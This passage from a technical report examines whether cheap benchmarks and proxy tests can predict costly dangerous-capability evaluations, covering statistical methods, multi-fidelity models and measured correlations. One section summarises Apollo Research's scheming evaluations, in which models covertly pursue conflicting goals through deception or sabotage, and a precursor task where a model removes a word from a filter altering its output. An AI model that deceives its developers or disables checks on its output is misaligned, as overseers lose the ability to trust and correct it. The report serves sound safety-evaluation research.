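where σ² is the variance of the expensive scores from task to task, and r is the correlation between the two scores across tasks. Using only the expensive scores gives a variance of σ²/n, so the factor in brackets is what the cheap scores contribute. Dividing n by this factor gives the number of expensive tasks that would have been equally informative without any cheap ones. For n = 40:

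| Correlation r | Worth with 2,000 cheap-only tasks | Worth with unlimited cheap tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 47 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 53 | 53 |
| 0.8 | 107 | 111 |
| 0.9 | 194 | 211 |

If the correlation between cheap and expert scores is 0.8, 40 expert-scored tasks are as informative as about 107 would be without the cheap scores. If it is 0.4, they are only as informative as about 47. Adding cheap tasks beyond the first 2,000 hardly helps. Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb is that cheap scores reduce the number of expensive scores needed by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between the two. They also show that when both scores are pass or fail, no other method that is unbiased in large samples can do better.

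The rule can be used to judge a standard that Vaccaro and colleagues suggest for safe proxy tasks. They would map tasks by similarity and rely on a proxy only if it predicts results on tasks within a set distance, with an R² above, for example, 0.25. R² is the share of variance explained, so 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. In prediction-powered inference, a proxy that barely passed would save a quarter of the expensive tasks, and the other three quarters would still have to be run.

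Agreement rates can make a proxy look better than it is. Suppose a model passes 30% of tasks on the full-scale test, and the proxy agrees on 80% of the passes and 80% of the failures. By Chen and colleagues' formulas for pass/fail scores, the correlation between the two tests is 0.57, and adding the proxy makes 40 full-scale tasks as informative as 58. If the model passes 5% of tasks, the same agreement rates give a correlation of 0.31, and 40 tasks become as informative as 44. Most of the proxy's passes are then false alarms. The low pass rate matters most because a model that is just beginning to acquire a dangerous skill would pass few of the full-scale tasks.

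The table is also somewhat optimistic, because it assumes that the evaluators know the best weight, when in practice they estimate it from the same 40 tasks. *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that for one common version of the method, the usual estimate of the variance is always lower than that for the expensive scores alone, so the cheap scores appear to help even when they don't. In experiments, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, found that with 40 or fewer expensive scores, the resulting confidence intervals were too narrow and missed the true value more often than they should.

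Emmenegger and colleagues avoided this by fixing the weight at 1, but that is safe only with a good proxy. If the two scores vary equally and their correlation is 0.4, a weight of 1 makes the 40 full-scale tasks only as informative as 33 would be without the proxy. It is safer to estimate the weight on one part of the full-scale sample and the correction on another, though this leaves fewer tasks for each estimate.

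### Measured savings on ordinary benchmarks

Since 2025, researchers have extended the method in several ways and tried it on ordinary AI benchmarks, but not on tests of dangerous capabilities.

One extension decides how many tasks deserve the expensive score. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best fraction for a given budget. If a cheap score costs c and an expensive one C, and M is the mean squared difference between them, the fraction is

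p = √( (c/C) × M / (σ² − M) )

For example, if the expensive score costs 100 times as much as the cheap one and M is half of σ², evaluators should get the expensive score for one task in ten. If M is close to σ² or above it, they should get it for every task. When some tasks are harder to judge than others, it is better still to get the expensive score more often for tasks where the cheap score is likely to be wrong.

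Their main experiment estimated how often raters prefer GPT-4's answers to those of Claude 2.1. The varying policy reached a typical error of 5 percentage points at about 40% of the cost of using only the expensive rater. On a subset with only the easiest and hardest comparisons, the cost was about 50%. But the "expensive" rater was also an AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, queried ten times per comparison. The cheap rater was a smaller model that the researchers had trained to imitate it. Such closely related raters should agree more than a benchmark and a human trial would. The policy's settings also came from comparisons between other models, and the gain was smaller when the researchers had to learn the settings from 200 fully scored examples.

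Evaluators often have several proxies. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing which to use and how often, and the best mix depends on the budget. For estimating human preferences between two chatbots, a cheap AI rater was the best single proxy on a small budget, and combining it with a more expensive rater was better on a larger one. The more expensive rater was never worth using alone, because its scores correlated with human judgements no better than the cheap one's. In another experiment, raters that reasoned for longer did better but were not always less biased. In all three experiments, the paper's method of combining proxies had lower error than every alternative at every budget.

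Emmenegger and colleagues asked whether a small evaluation can benefit from what other small evaluations show about a proxy. They had 72 comparisons of how AI models answer election questions for different users, each with human scores for only 40 pairs of answers. They proved that sharing this information helps only if the relation between cheap and expensive scores is curved. Correcting a proxy that scores too high by a constant amount, or that stretches the scale, gains nothing, because shifting or stretching a score doesn't change its correlation with anything. In their data the relation was curved, and sharing narrowed the intervals.

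A proxy can also be better on some kinds of task than on others. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) makes a separate correction for each subject or level of difficulty. Across eight benchmarks, three models and three sample sizes, it reports relative efficiencies between 2.73 and 11.03. A relative efficiency of 3 means an estimate is as precise as one from three times as many expensive scores. Separate estimates could be more useful to a developer than an overall average, since a model that is weak at most of biology might still be strong at the one step that matters.

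The proxy score can also come from models other than the one being tested. *CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier models' scores on the same questions to predict how the new model would do on questions it has not attempted, then corrects the predictions as before. Averaged over five benchmarks, it needed about 45% of the questions to reach a precision that otherwise took 60%. This is still the across-tasks problem, because the method estimates one model's average on one test.

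Most of these savings are modest but worthwhile. They require a large pool of tasks, any of which evaluators could score the expensive way. Expert grading of written plans meets this requirement, as do many agent tasks. The Active Site trial doesn't, because it had only five tasks and evaluators couldn't draw a random sample of 40 from them. Each task also took novices weeks, so the trial's cost came from the people rather than the scoring.

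### Choosing an input space for models

The across-models problem lacks random sampling, because the next model is not a random draw from the same pool as earlier ones. It is usually larger or better trained, and developers want to know about it because it is different. A prediction therefore needs an assumption about how results change from one model to another. A Gaussian process assumes that models close together in x have similar results. This assumption requires a definition of x, and each of the obvious choices has a drawback.

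Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is a single number that the developer knows. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) uses two closely related quantities, a model's size and the amount of its training data, to predict results on 12 benchmarks through a few underlying skills. But two models with the same compute can have different scores if one had better data or more fine-tuning. Compute alone then doesn't determine the score, and the difference between the two scores becomes part of the noise.

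A model's release date is public even when its compute is secret, but the date is a poor description of the model because a company may release a small, cheap model months after a large one.

A general ability score summarises results on many benchmarks in one number, much as examiners estimate a student's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. With this score as the input instead of compute, two models with the same compute but different skill would have different inputs. However, the score doesn't show where a model's strengths lie, so a model that is excellent at programming and mediocre at biology can have the same score as one with the opposite strengths.

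A vector of separate benchmark scores preserves a model's profile of strengths and weaknesses but has too many dimensions for the data. *PACE* (2026) uses items from 19 benchmarks to predict results on four more expensive tests of agents, and had 100 features but only 14 models to learn from. Fourteen results can't determine 100 weights, so the fit depends heavily on the method's assumptions. Gaussian processes have a related difficulty, since points in many dimensions tend to be far apart and the prediction for a model with no near neighbours is little more than the prior. *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) compared 15 methods for finding the optimum of a function from low-fidelity and high-fidelity runs. The standard autoregressive Gaussian process beat all the others on two versions of a smooth function with few inputs, ending within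 0.07 and 0.05 of the optimum, while the best of the newer methods ended 0.43 and 1.24 away. It had no such lead on the other functions.

If x is the proxy score itself, something odd happens to the Kennedy–O'Hagan model. The cheap result at x is then x by definition, and the equation becomes

y_H(x) = ρx + δ(x) + ε

This is ordinary Gaussian process regression around a straight line. Unlike in engineering, there is no proxy function left to learn, so benchmark scores for models without a trial do not improve the prediction. The number of models with both a benchmark score and a trial result therefore matters far more than the size of SecureBio's dashboard.

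Engineers also choose the inputs for their accurate runs, as Forrester and colleagues did with their four. Researchers can do the same with AI models if the models are small enough to train for the purpose. *Data Mixture Optimization* (2025) drew on 472 training runs of language models that varied the mix of training data, the size of the model and the number of training steps. At the scale of leading models, an evaluator can't have a model built halfway between two existing ones to fill a gap in the data. Trials mostly use the best models of the day, so paired results cluster near the highest capability level of the time, and the next model usually falls above their range.

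A developer has slightly more freedom than an outside evaluator to test models of intermediate ability. It can use copies of the model saved earlier in training, use smaller versions if it has them, or limit how long the model reasons. But testing one of these in the laboratory would cost something like the $1.9 million spent on the Active Site trial, for a model that nobody intends to release. Saved copies of one model also share its training data and design, so a developer would learn much less about a different model from ten of them than from ten independent models.

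### Pass or fail results and the logit scale

A wing simulator outputs a quantity such as drag, which can take a wide range of values, whereas the result of a dangerous-capability test is often a proportion, such as 12 of 40 attacks succeeding or 5 of 77 people finishing the task. A proportion must lie between 0 and 1, but a Gaussian process can predict values outside that range. A straight-line correction that fits models with success rates between 5% and 40% might predict 110% for a stronger model.

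The usual remedy is to work with the logit, the logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = log( p / (1 − p) )

A success rate of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so a prediction of any size converts back into a valid percentage. It also stretches differences near 0% and 100%, where equal steps in ability produce ever smaller changes in the success rate. In the two earlier hypothetical trials, AI raises success from 2% to 6% and from 30% to 60%. The first gain is larger as a ratio and the second is larger as a difference, but they are nearly equal on the logit scale, at 1.14 and 1.25. If ability with the model acts on this scale, a smooth correction has a much better chance of fitting both trials.

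The noise is still unequal on the logit scale. With 40 attempts, the standard error of a logit is about 0.32 when the true success rate is 50%, but 0.73 when it is 5%. If no attempt succeeds, the logit is minus infinity. A careful analysis would therefore treat each result as a count of successes out of a number of attempts, and model the underlying logit with a Gaussian process. The exact formulas for the posterior then no longer apply, so it has to be approximated.

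The extra care may not always be worth it. *BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) estimates an AI model's score on a whole benchmark from a subset of its questions. Modelling right and wrong answers explicitly was slower and less accurate than treating the scores as normally distributed. The normal approximation is usually good for an average over a whole benchmark, but it would be much worse for a trial in which 5 people out of 77 succeed. The estimates also improved greatly when right or wrong was replaced with the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. This finding may be more useful for rare successes, since a human trial could do something similar by recording how far each participant got.

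### Noise in estimates of uplift

Uplift is noisier than a score because it compares two groups. If p₁ is the success rate of n₁ people with AI and p₀ that of n₀ people without it, the variance of the difference is

Var = p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀

The variance of the difference is the sum of the two groups' variances. Splitting a fixed number of people equally into groups with and without AI, instead of giving AI to all of them, roughly quadruples the variance and so doubles the standard error.

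The largest trial, by Active Site, had 77 people with AI and 76 without. If 20% of the first group and 10% of the second succeeded in a trial with groups of that size, the estimated uplift would be 10 percentage points with a standard error of 5.7. The 95% interval would run from about −1 to 21, so the trial could not distinguish a doubling of the success rate from no effect. By comparison, a score of about 50% on the 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test has a standard error of 2.8 points, if the questions are treated as a random sample.

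The uplift ratio is least reliable for tasks that almost nobody can do without help, which are the most worrying ones. With groups of the same size and true success rates of 2% without help and 6% with it, the approximation that Chen and colleagues use gives a 95% interval for the ratio from about 0.5 to 18. With rates of 30% and 60%, the interval is 1.4 to 2.9.

A proxy can reduce only part of this noise. Chen and colleagues show that when two groups are compared, proxy scores reduce each group's variance by that group's own r². A benchmark score describes the AI model, which the control group doesn't use, so the score can't predict how that group will do. One could reuse control results from earlier trials, but only if the new participants are as skilled as the earlier ones and have equally good search tools.

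An easier way to reduce noise when comparing two AI models is to give both the same questions. The luck of drawing easy or hard questions then affects both models alike and cancels out. Fisch and colleagues found that this, combined with their use of earlier models' scores, narrowed the intervals for differences by more than 30% on average. The equivalent for uplift would be to have each person do the task both with and without AI, but someone who learned a laboratory technique with an AI model's help would still know it on the second attempt.

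When a new trial's result disagrees with the prediction, the correction may be wrong or the trial may have been noisy. *Predicting the Output From a Stochastic Computer Model* addresses an engineering version of this problem, in which a noisy simulator has a noise-free approximation. It models the noisy output as the sum of two Gaussian processes, one for the approximation and one for what the approximation misses, and gets good predictions from a small number of noisy runs. A benchmark, which developers can repeat as often as they like, can take the place of the noise-free approximation. But engineers can measure a simulator's noise directly by running it again at the same input, which takes only computing time. Nobody has repeated the Active Site trial with the same models, so its noise has not been measured this way.

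### Tests without a single order of fidelity

With more than two tests, the Kennedy–O'Hagan model needs them ranked from roughest to most accurate, because it links each test to the one directly below it. Tests of dangerous capabilities often can't be ranked this way. A laboratory trial involves both human participants and a chain of steps. An on-screen trial with novices has only the participants and a long agent task has only the chain of steps, so neither is a rougher version of the other.

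Physicists have the same difficulty. In *A graphical multi-fidelity Gaussian process model*, Ji, Mak and colleagues (2022) describe simulations of colliding atomic nuclei that run in three stages, each of which can use a faster or a more accurate program. One combination of programs may be more accurate than another at the first stage and less accurate at the last. To use the standard multi-fidelity model, which needs the simulations ranked by accuracy, researchers then have to discard some of them or rank them arbitrarily.

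Ji and colleagues replace the ranking with a graph. Each program is a node, and an arrow leads from one program to another if the second is a direct refinement of the first. The accurate result is a weighted sum of the results of all the programs with arrows into it, plus a discrepancy. With two cheaper tests A and B,

f_H(x) = ρ_A f_A(x) + ρ_B f_B(x) + δ(x)

One test of this approach used an accurate function with 20 inputs and four versions of it that took less compute to run but did not form a sequence. A Gaussian process that used only 25 runs of the accurate function predicted poorly. Adding runs of two of the other versions, which could be put in order, helped slightly. Using all four versions and the graph gave much better predictions.

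Without the discrepancy, this is the formula that Vaccaro and colleagues propose for predicting uplift from a weighted sum of benchmark scores. The graph adds a way to represent what the weighted sum misses, and a reason to include some tests and not others. Ji and colleagues draw their graph from knowledge of how the programs work, such as a physicist's knowledge that one program is a simplification of another. But nobody made the Virology Capabilities Test by simplifying a laboratory trial, so an arrow between them would be a guess. The relationship is clear in some cases, such as a simulated company network without defenders and the same network with them. Each arrow also adds another scale factor, which researchers would have to estimate from the same few paired results.

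For the across-tasks problem, Cowen-Breen and colleagues weight the proxies using estimates of how strongly each one correlates with the expensive score and with the other proxies. This method doesn't need an order or a graph, and it worked with 250 fully scored examples.

### Gaussian processes already in use on AI models

No published study appears to have fitted a multi-fidelity Gaussian process to tests of AI capabilities, dangerous or otherwise. A few studies come close. *Data Mixture Optimization* uses a multi-fidelity Gaussian process to search for the best mix of training data, with small models and short training runs standing in for larger models and longer runs. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) uses linked Gaussian processes to predict how a model's performance will improve as it trains. Both methods reduce the cost of training, but neither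 relates a cheap test of a finished model to an expensive one.

The most similar method in testing is *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). It treats a model's score as an unknown function of the question, and uses other models' results to learn which questions tend to go right or wrong together. It then chooses each new question to reduce the uncertainty about the average as much as possible. *ProEval* needed 8 to 65 times fewer questions than competing methods to get within 1 percentage point of the true average. Before using earlier models' results, it checks which of those models behave like the new one, and gives no estimate if fewer than three do. A developer could adopt that rule for human trials, although at present it would nearly always prevent an estimate.

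*BayesAME* has more of the required mathematics. Its covariance function is the squared exponential, and it measures the distance between two groups of questions by how differently earlier models scored on them. To test several new models at once, Cordero Encinar and colleagues link the models' Gaussian processes through a linear model of coregionalization, in which each function is a weighted sum of shared underlying functions. The Kennedy–O'Hagan equation, f_H = ρf_L + δ, is a special case in which the underlying functions are f_L and δ. In principle, the same method could link a cheap and an expensive test of one model instead of linking two models. But the two tests would need a common list of questions, which a benchmark and a laboratory trial don't have.

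## Correlation between cheap and expensive tests

In the Kennedy–O'Hagan equation, the cheap test helps predict the expensive test's result only through the scale factor ρ, which is zero if the two results are uncorrelated. The across-models problem depends on the correlation across AI models, and the equation shows how much a given correlation helps with prediction.

Because δ is independent of f_L, the variance of the expensive result has two parts:

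Var(f_H) = ρ² Var(f_L) + Var(δ)

ρ is the slope of the best linear prediction of f_H from f_L, so the first part equals r² Var(f_H), where r is the correlation between the two results. That leaves

Var(δ) = (1 − r²) Var(f_H)

Someone who knows only the cheap result therefore has a typical error of √(1 − r²) times the spread of the expensive results:

| Correlation r | Variance explained | Error left, as a share of the original spread |
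|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 18% | 91% |
| 0.64 | 41% | 77% |
| 0.80 | 64% | 60% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 44% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 31% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 14% |

The prediction error falls slowly until the correlation is very high. Suppose that success rates in human trials of different AI models had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A proxy with a correlation of 0.9 would reduce the typical error from 15 points to 6.5, and a 95% range would still extend about 13 points on either side of the prediction.

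Paired results can reduce the error further if the correction varies in a simple way. In the example from Forrester and colleagues, the approximate and accurate functions have a correlation of only about 0.74 over the whole range, but the method still worked because the correction was a straight line. With AI models, the correction would have to be a simple function of something known about each model, such as its training compute, and a handful of paired results can't establish that. Most of the correction then acts as noise, and one can expect roughly the accuracy shown in the table.

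### Engineering results with weakly correlated data

Toal (2015), in *Some Considerations Regarding the Use of Multi-fidelity Kriging*, asked whether someone with a fixed budget should spend it all on accurate runs or replace some with cheap ones. On a standard test function with two inputs, Toal compared an emulator fitted to ten accurate runs with a Kennedy–O'Hagan model fitted to eight accurate runs and between 8 and 30 cheap ones. The Kennedy–O'Hagan model could do better only when r² between the cheap and accurate results was above about 0.6 (a correlation of 0.77).

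The cheap function could help without being close to the accurate one. In one version, its values were far too high or too low but rose and fell with the accurate ones, and the combined model was considerably better than a model built from the accurate runs alone. More cheap data could not make up for a poor correlation. When the correlation was near zero, going from 8 to 30 cheap runs made the emulator of the cheap function almost perfect but hardly improved predictions of the accurate one.

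Toal's rules of thumb are that the two functions should be well correlated, that cheap runs should outnumber accurate ones, and that the cheap runs should take between 10% and 80% of the budget. If the last rule carried over to AI, testers who spent nearly all their budget on benchmarks would learn less about full-scale results than if they had spent it all on trials.

In *Multifidelity-Augmented Gaussian Process Inputs for Surrogate Modeling from Scarce Data*, Rex, Qian and Peterson (2026) note that many methods assume a correlation above 95%. They deliberately chose cheap functions below Toal's threshold, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.42. They had 10 runs of the accurate function, 100 of the better cheap one and 250 of the worse. Adding the 350 cheap runs didn't help and may have hurt slightly, since the Kennedy–O'Hagan model had an error of 0.090, compared with 0.074 for ordinary Gaussian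 process regression on the 10 accurate runs alone.

The Kennedy–O'Hagan model's error was only partly due to low correlation. The accurate function in this test is sin(2πx) multiplied by exp(−x), and the two cheap functions are sin(2πx) and exp(−x). Multiplying the cheap functions gives the accurate one exactly, but the model can only scale and add. Whatever the value of ρ, the correction wiggles about as much as the accurate function. Rex and colleagues' own method, which can combine cheap results nonlinearly, reduced the error to 0.037.

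The Kennedy–O'Hagan model clearly helped in two realistic problems in the same paper. The first was to predict how fast a flame spreads at temperatures up to 850 kelvin from 16 accurate runs at 450 and 550 kelvin. The model's error at 850 kelvin was 0.036, compared with 0.168 for regression on the accurate runs alone. It also had runs at the high temperatures from programs that needed less compute and simulated simplified versions of the same chemistry. The second problem was a supersonic flow with 45 accurate data points, where the model had about a fifth of the error of ordinary regression.

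Judge, Mroz and colleagues (2024) found an even higher threshold in *Applying Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Chemistry*. They searched for the best candidate in four problems, including porous materials and molecules for solar cells. In single runs, adding cheap data sped up the search in the problems with correlations of 0.88 and 0.91, but not in those with correlations of 0.76 and 0.97. They then varied both the correlation and the cost of the cheap data in two of the problems. Cheap data consistently helped only when the correlation was above 0.9 and the cheap data cost 10 to 100 times less than the accurate data. These results are noisy (in one problem, averaging over five runs changed which method won), and finding the best candidate is a different task from predicting how a given one will perform. Still, they show that even a correlation of 0.97 doesn't guarantee that cheap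 data will help.

In *Practical multi-fidelity machine learning* (2024), predictions also got steadily worse across three cheap data sets as their correlation with the accurate data fell. In *A survey on multi-fidelity surrogates for simulators with functional outputs* (2024), Brunel, Balesdent and colleagues tested more than a dozen methods on fluid-flow problems and found that most did better than methods using accurate data alone. They advise choosing a method partly by how strongly the simulators correlate.

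*Characterising harmful data sources when constructing multi-fidelity surrogate models* (Andrés-Thió, Muñoz and Smith-Miles, 2024) argues that Toal's advice to ignore a poorly correlated source has two weaknesses. First, a cheap source can help if it is accurate in some regions, even when its overall correlation with the expensive source is low. For AI, that might mean a proxy that works well for one family of models. Second, Toal and later researchers calculated the correlation from far more data than anyone has in practice.

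That second weakness matters a great deal for AI tests. If ten models had paired results and the measured correlation was 0.9, the usual 95% interval for the true correlation would run from 0.62 to 0.98. That range includes values at which Toal's results suggest ignoring the proxy and values at which the proxy is excellent. With five models, the interval would run from 0.09 to 0.99. The lower end would pass Toal's threshold only with more than 20 paired models at the same measured correlation.

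### Predicting agent benchmarks from cheaper tests

The best evidence that cheap tests of AI models can predict results on expensive ones comes from ordinary software and assistant tasks. *PACE* tries to predict scores on four benchmarks for agents. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent fixes real bugs in software projects. SWE-bench Multimodal adds screenshots and other images to the bug reports. In SWT-bench, the agent writes tests that expose a bug, and in GAIA it answers questions that require web browsing and other tools.

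The cheap material is a pool of 44,238 items from 19 benchmarks that need no agent. For each target, *PACE* picks 100 items. It favours those on which the models' scores follow their order on the target, and gives some weight to items that reflect the main differences between models across the whole pool. A linear regression then turns a model's results on the 100 items into a predicted score. To check the method, the researchers left out one of the 14 models, picked the items and fitted the regression with the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score. They repeated this for every model:

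| Target | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84% |

(A rank correlation compares only the order of the models. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.)

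The result is impressive because the 100 items cost less than 1% as much as the full benchmarks, but a small average error doesn't always mean the predictions are good. SWE-bench Verified has both the smallest error and the lowest correlation, presumably because the 14 models score close together on it, so even a poor guess is only a few points off. In the paper's appendix, one setting of a rival method had an average error of only 7.49 points, even though its predictions had no rank correlation with the true scores. *PACE*'s average error of 3.80 points is about half that.

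For SWE-bench Verified, the Pearson correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.61 across 14 models. The paper gives no error bars, but a sample of that size implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.86.

A proxy that more closely resembles the expensive test can correlate with it much better on the same benchmark, though it saves less. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stops an agent's attempt at a task as soon as its behaviour makes success or failure nearly certain. For example, an agent that keeps retrying the same edit and getting the same error will probably fail. On SWE-bench Verified, scores from these shortened runs had a rank correlation of 0.991 with the full scores across 16 agents, but the method removed only 26% of the steps. A full run cost between $715 and $935 for three leading models, so a shortened run would still cost hundreds of dollars. *PACE*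 saves over 99% of the cost but has a rank correlation of 0.67.

Brown, Du Toit and colleagues (2025), in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, want to predict performance on dangerous tasks that require an agent to work alone for a long time. They wrote simple tests of skills that such tasks should need, including persistence, dexterity and adaptability, and a program can generate any number of these tests. Their adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One test takes only about ten steps but correlates strongly with many that take hundreds.

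Brown and colleagues call these results preliminary. Their model predicted agents' SWE-bench scores correctly, but its error bars were so large that the predictions could be correct without being very informative. The 0.95 correlation is also the highest of several, and the highest of several noisy correlations tends to be an overestimate. Its reliability depends on how many models it was calculated from. With ten models, the 95% interval would run from 0.80 to 0.99, before correcting for the selection of the highest correlation. According to the table at the start of this section, a correlation of 0.80 leaves about 60% of the original spread unexplained, and 0.99 leaves about 14%.

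### Apollo Research's early-warning tests for scheming

Apollo Research got a less encouraging result when it checked its own tests. It tests AI models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of the model's developers or users. In May 2024 it built "precursor" tests for skills a model would need to scheme. That December it published tests of scheming itself, in which a model has a goal, discovers that its developers want something else, and may respond with deception or sabotage. *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) examines whether the earlier tests would have given warning of the later results.

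Some precursor tests required a model to reason about itself. In one, the model had to send an email containing a certain word, but a filter garbled that word in everything the model wrote. The model had to notice this and remove the word from the filter's list. Other tests required the model to keep track of what someone else knew. In one of these, it had to hide a doctor's email from a user who wanted the sex of their baby to be a surprise. Each test had easy, medium and hard versions, which differed in how many hints the model got. Apollo Research ran every test 100 times on each of 22 models.

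In one analysis, Apollo Research tried to predict scheming scores from precursor scores with a straight line. R² was low, and it notes that real predictions would be worse, because nobody could know in advance which scheming tests were the most predictable. The easy versions of the precursor tests were somewhat useful as predictors, but the hard versions were unhelpful or misleading. Apollo Research attributes this to the hard versions requiring a single unexpected insight. On the filter task, for example, even very capable models often scored zero, because models rarely have reason to check whether something is altering their output.

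Developers use precursor tests as alarms more than as predictors of an exact score, so Apollo Research also did a threshold analysis. This involves choosing an alarm threshold, the score on the precursor tests that should raise the alarm, and a danger threshold, the score on the scheming tests that would count as dangerous. A miss is a model that scores below the alarm threshold but above the danger threshold. A false alarm is the reverse. For example, if the alarm threshold is 0.3 and the danger threshold is 0.1, a model that scores 0.2 on the precursor tests and 0.4 on the scheming tests is a miss.

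Apollo Research tried a grid of ten thresholds on each test at each level of difficulty. Some pairs had few misses, but often for an almost trivial reason, such as a danger threshold of 0.85, which a model had to exceed to count as a miss. A useful alarm should go off before the danger arrives, so the alarm threshold should not have to be lower than the danger threshold. Many pairs that met this condition had misses, and Apollo Research called the miss rates "unacceptably bad for high-risk cases".

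Apollo Research acknowledges that a scheming score depends on both what a model can do and what it is inclined to do. A very capable model with no inclination to deceive scores zero. If inclination accounted for half the variance in scheming scores and was unrelated to ability, even a perfect test of ability would have a correlation of only 0.71 with those scores. The precursor tests may therefore have measured ability well, even though they predicted scheming poorly. The result still shows that a developer can't rely on a proxy for ability when the outcome also depends on something else, such as the participants in a laboratory trial.

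### General ability as a common cause

*PACE* and Brown et al. found high correlations, but Apollo Research found low ones. General ability is one likely reason. A model that is better at most things will usually do better on both a cheap test and an expensive one, even if the tests share no particular skill.

Apollo Research's figures allow a rough check. Its precursor scores correlated at 0.816 with a published index of general intelligence, and its scheming scores at only 0.412, just short of statistical significance with 22 models. If general ability were all that the two sets of tests shared, the correlation between them would be the product of these numbers, 0.34, and the precursor scores would explain about 11% of the variance in scheming scores. We should therefore expect a low R² if the precursor tests mostly measured general ability and scheming depended on it only weakly.

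When both tests depend strongly on general ability, the same mechanism produces a high correlation that is easy to over-interpret. The standard tool for detecting this is the partial correlation, which measures how closely two scores agree among models of equal general ability. Writing P for the proxy, F for the full-scale test and G for general ability, it is

r(P, F given G) = (r_PF − r_PG r_FG) / √((1 − r_PG²)(1 − r_FG²))

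If a virology benchmark has a correlation of 0.8 with laboratory results, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, then the partial correlation between the benchmark and laboratory results, controlling for general ability, is −0.05. The benchmark would therefore add almost nothing to a general ability score in predicting laboratory results.

A proxy that mostly reflects general ability still works as long as danger rises with general ability. It fails when a developer changes one without the other. If a company trained a mid-sized model heavily on laboratory protocols, the proxy would miss the added danger. It would raise a false alarm if another company removed virology from the training data of a very strong model. Missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, and someone with bad intentions might build a specialised model.

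The items that *PACE* picked for SWE-bench Verified suggest that it relies largely on general ability. The benchmark involves only text and code, yet 63 of the 100 items came from two benchmarks of visual puzzles and web pages. According to the paper, these items were picked because they separate the leading models most sharply, whereas most of the 14 models already handle the coding items. This makes statistical sense, but a coding model that couldn't process images would fail those 63 items however good it was at fixing bugs.

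Safety-related scores don't always rise together. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues tested 192 models on more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Three underlying traits, which they interpret as strictness in refusing, truthfulness and sensitivity to harmful contexts, explained 77% of the variation between models. Some benchmarks were negatively correlated because some reward refusing harmful requests and others reward not refusing harmless ones. A high score on a proxy for one safety property can therefore predict a low score on another.

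The four target tests in *PACE* measure abilities that aren't dangerous, and they give a model no reason to underperform. The results probably carry over best to cyber ranges, where an agent also uses software tools over many steps. They are weaker evidence about tests that measure a model's inclinations or involve people.

### Correlation among the strongest models

A correlation also depends on the choice of models. If half are small models from three years ago and half are large new ones, almost any two tests will give the new ones higher scores. The correlation will then be high even if neither test can rank the new models correctly. Developers care mostly about the strongest models, which differ little from one another.

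A standard formula shows the size of the effect. Let r be the correlation across all models, and let u be the spread of proxy scores among the strongest models divided by the spread among all of them. If the proxy's errors are as large for strong models as for weak ones, the correlation among the strongest is

r′ = u r / √(1 − r² + u² r²)

| Correlation across all models | Strongest models have half the spread | Strongest models have a quarter of the spread |
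|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

This could account for part of the difference between Brown and colleagues' correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench and *PACE*'s 0.61 with SWE-bench Verified, which is a selection of tasks from the same benchmark. *PACE* used only leading models from 2025 and 2026. If their abilities varied a quarter as much as those of Brown and colleagues' models, a proxy of the same quality would produce both figures. (The proxies were different too, and both figures are uncertain.)

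Comparing models over a narrower range of scores can lower the correlation, but it doesn't make the proxy's errors larger in percentage points. Someone who wants to know whether a new model will succeed in more than 20% of attempts should therefore compare the proxy's typical error with the distance between its prediction and 20%. A correlation of 0.6 can be good enough if all the models are far below the threshold, but even 0.95 can be too low if the threshold falls in the middle of the strongest group, where a developer is most likely to need an answer.

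### Choosing among thousands of items with few models

With enough candidate items, some will match the target by chance. If all 44,238 items in *PACE*'s pool gave every model a random score, then with 13 models to learn from, roughly 340 items would still have a rank correlation with the target above 0.7 or below −0.7. The list of 100 could therefore consist entirely of noise and still fit those 13 models very well.

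When *PACE* used two standard regression methods, Lasso and Ridge, to choose items and fit weights in one step, both overfit. Lasso's average error rose from 0.51 points on the models used for fitting to 5.69 points on new models, and its rank correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.46. Judged only by its fit, the proxy would have looked almost perfect. *PACE*'s own method evaluates each item separately before fitting any weights, and its rank correlation fell much less, from 0.91 to 0.81.

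*PACE*'s results on SWE-bench Verified were still fragile. Each model's target score is an average over a few hundred tasks and depends partly on luck, so *PACE* fits its regression to many resampled versions of that average. Without this resampling, the rank correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.39, even though the selected items were the same.

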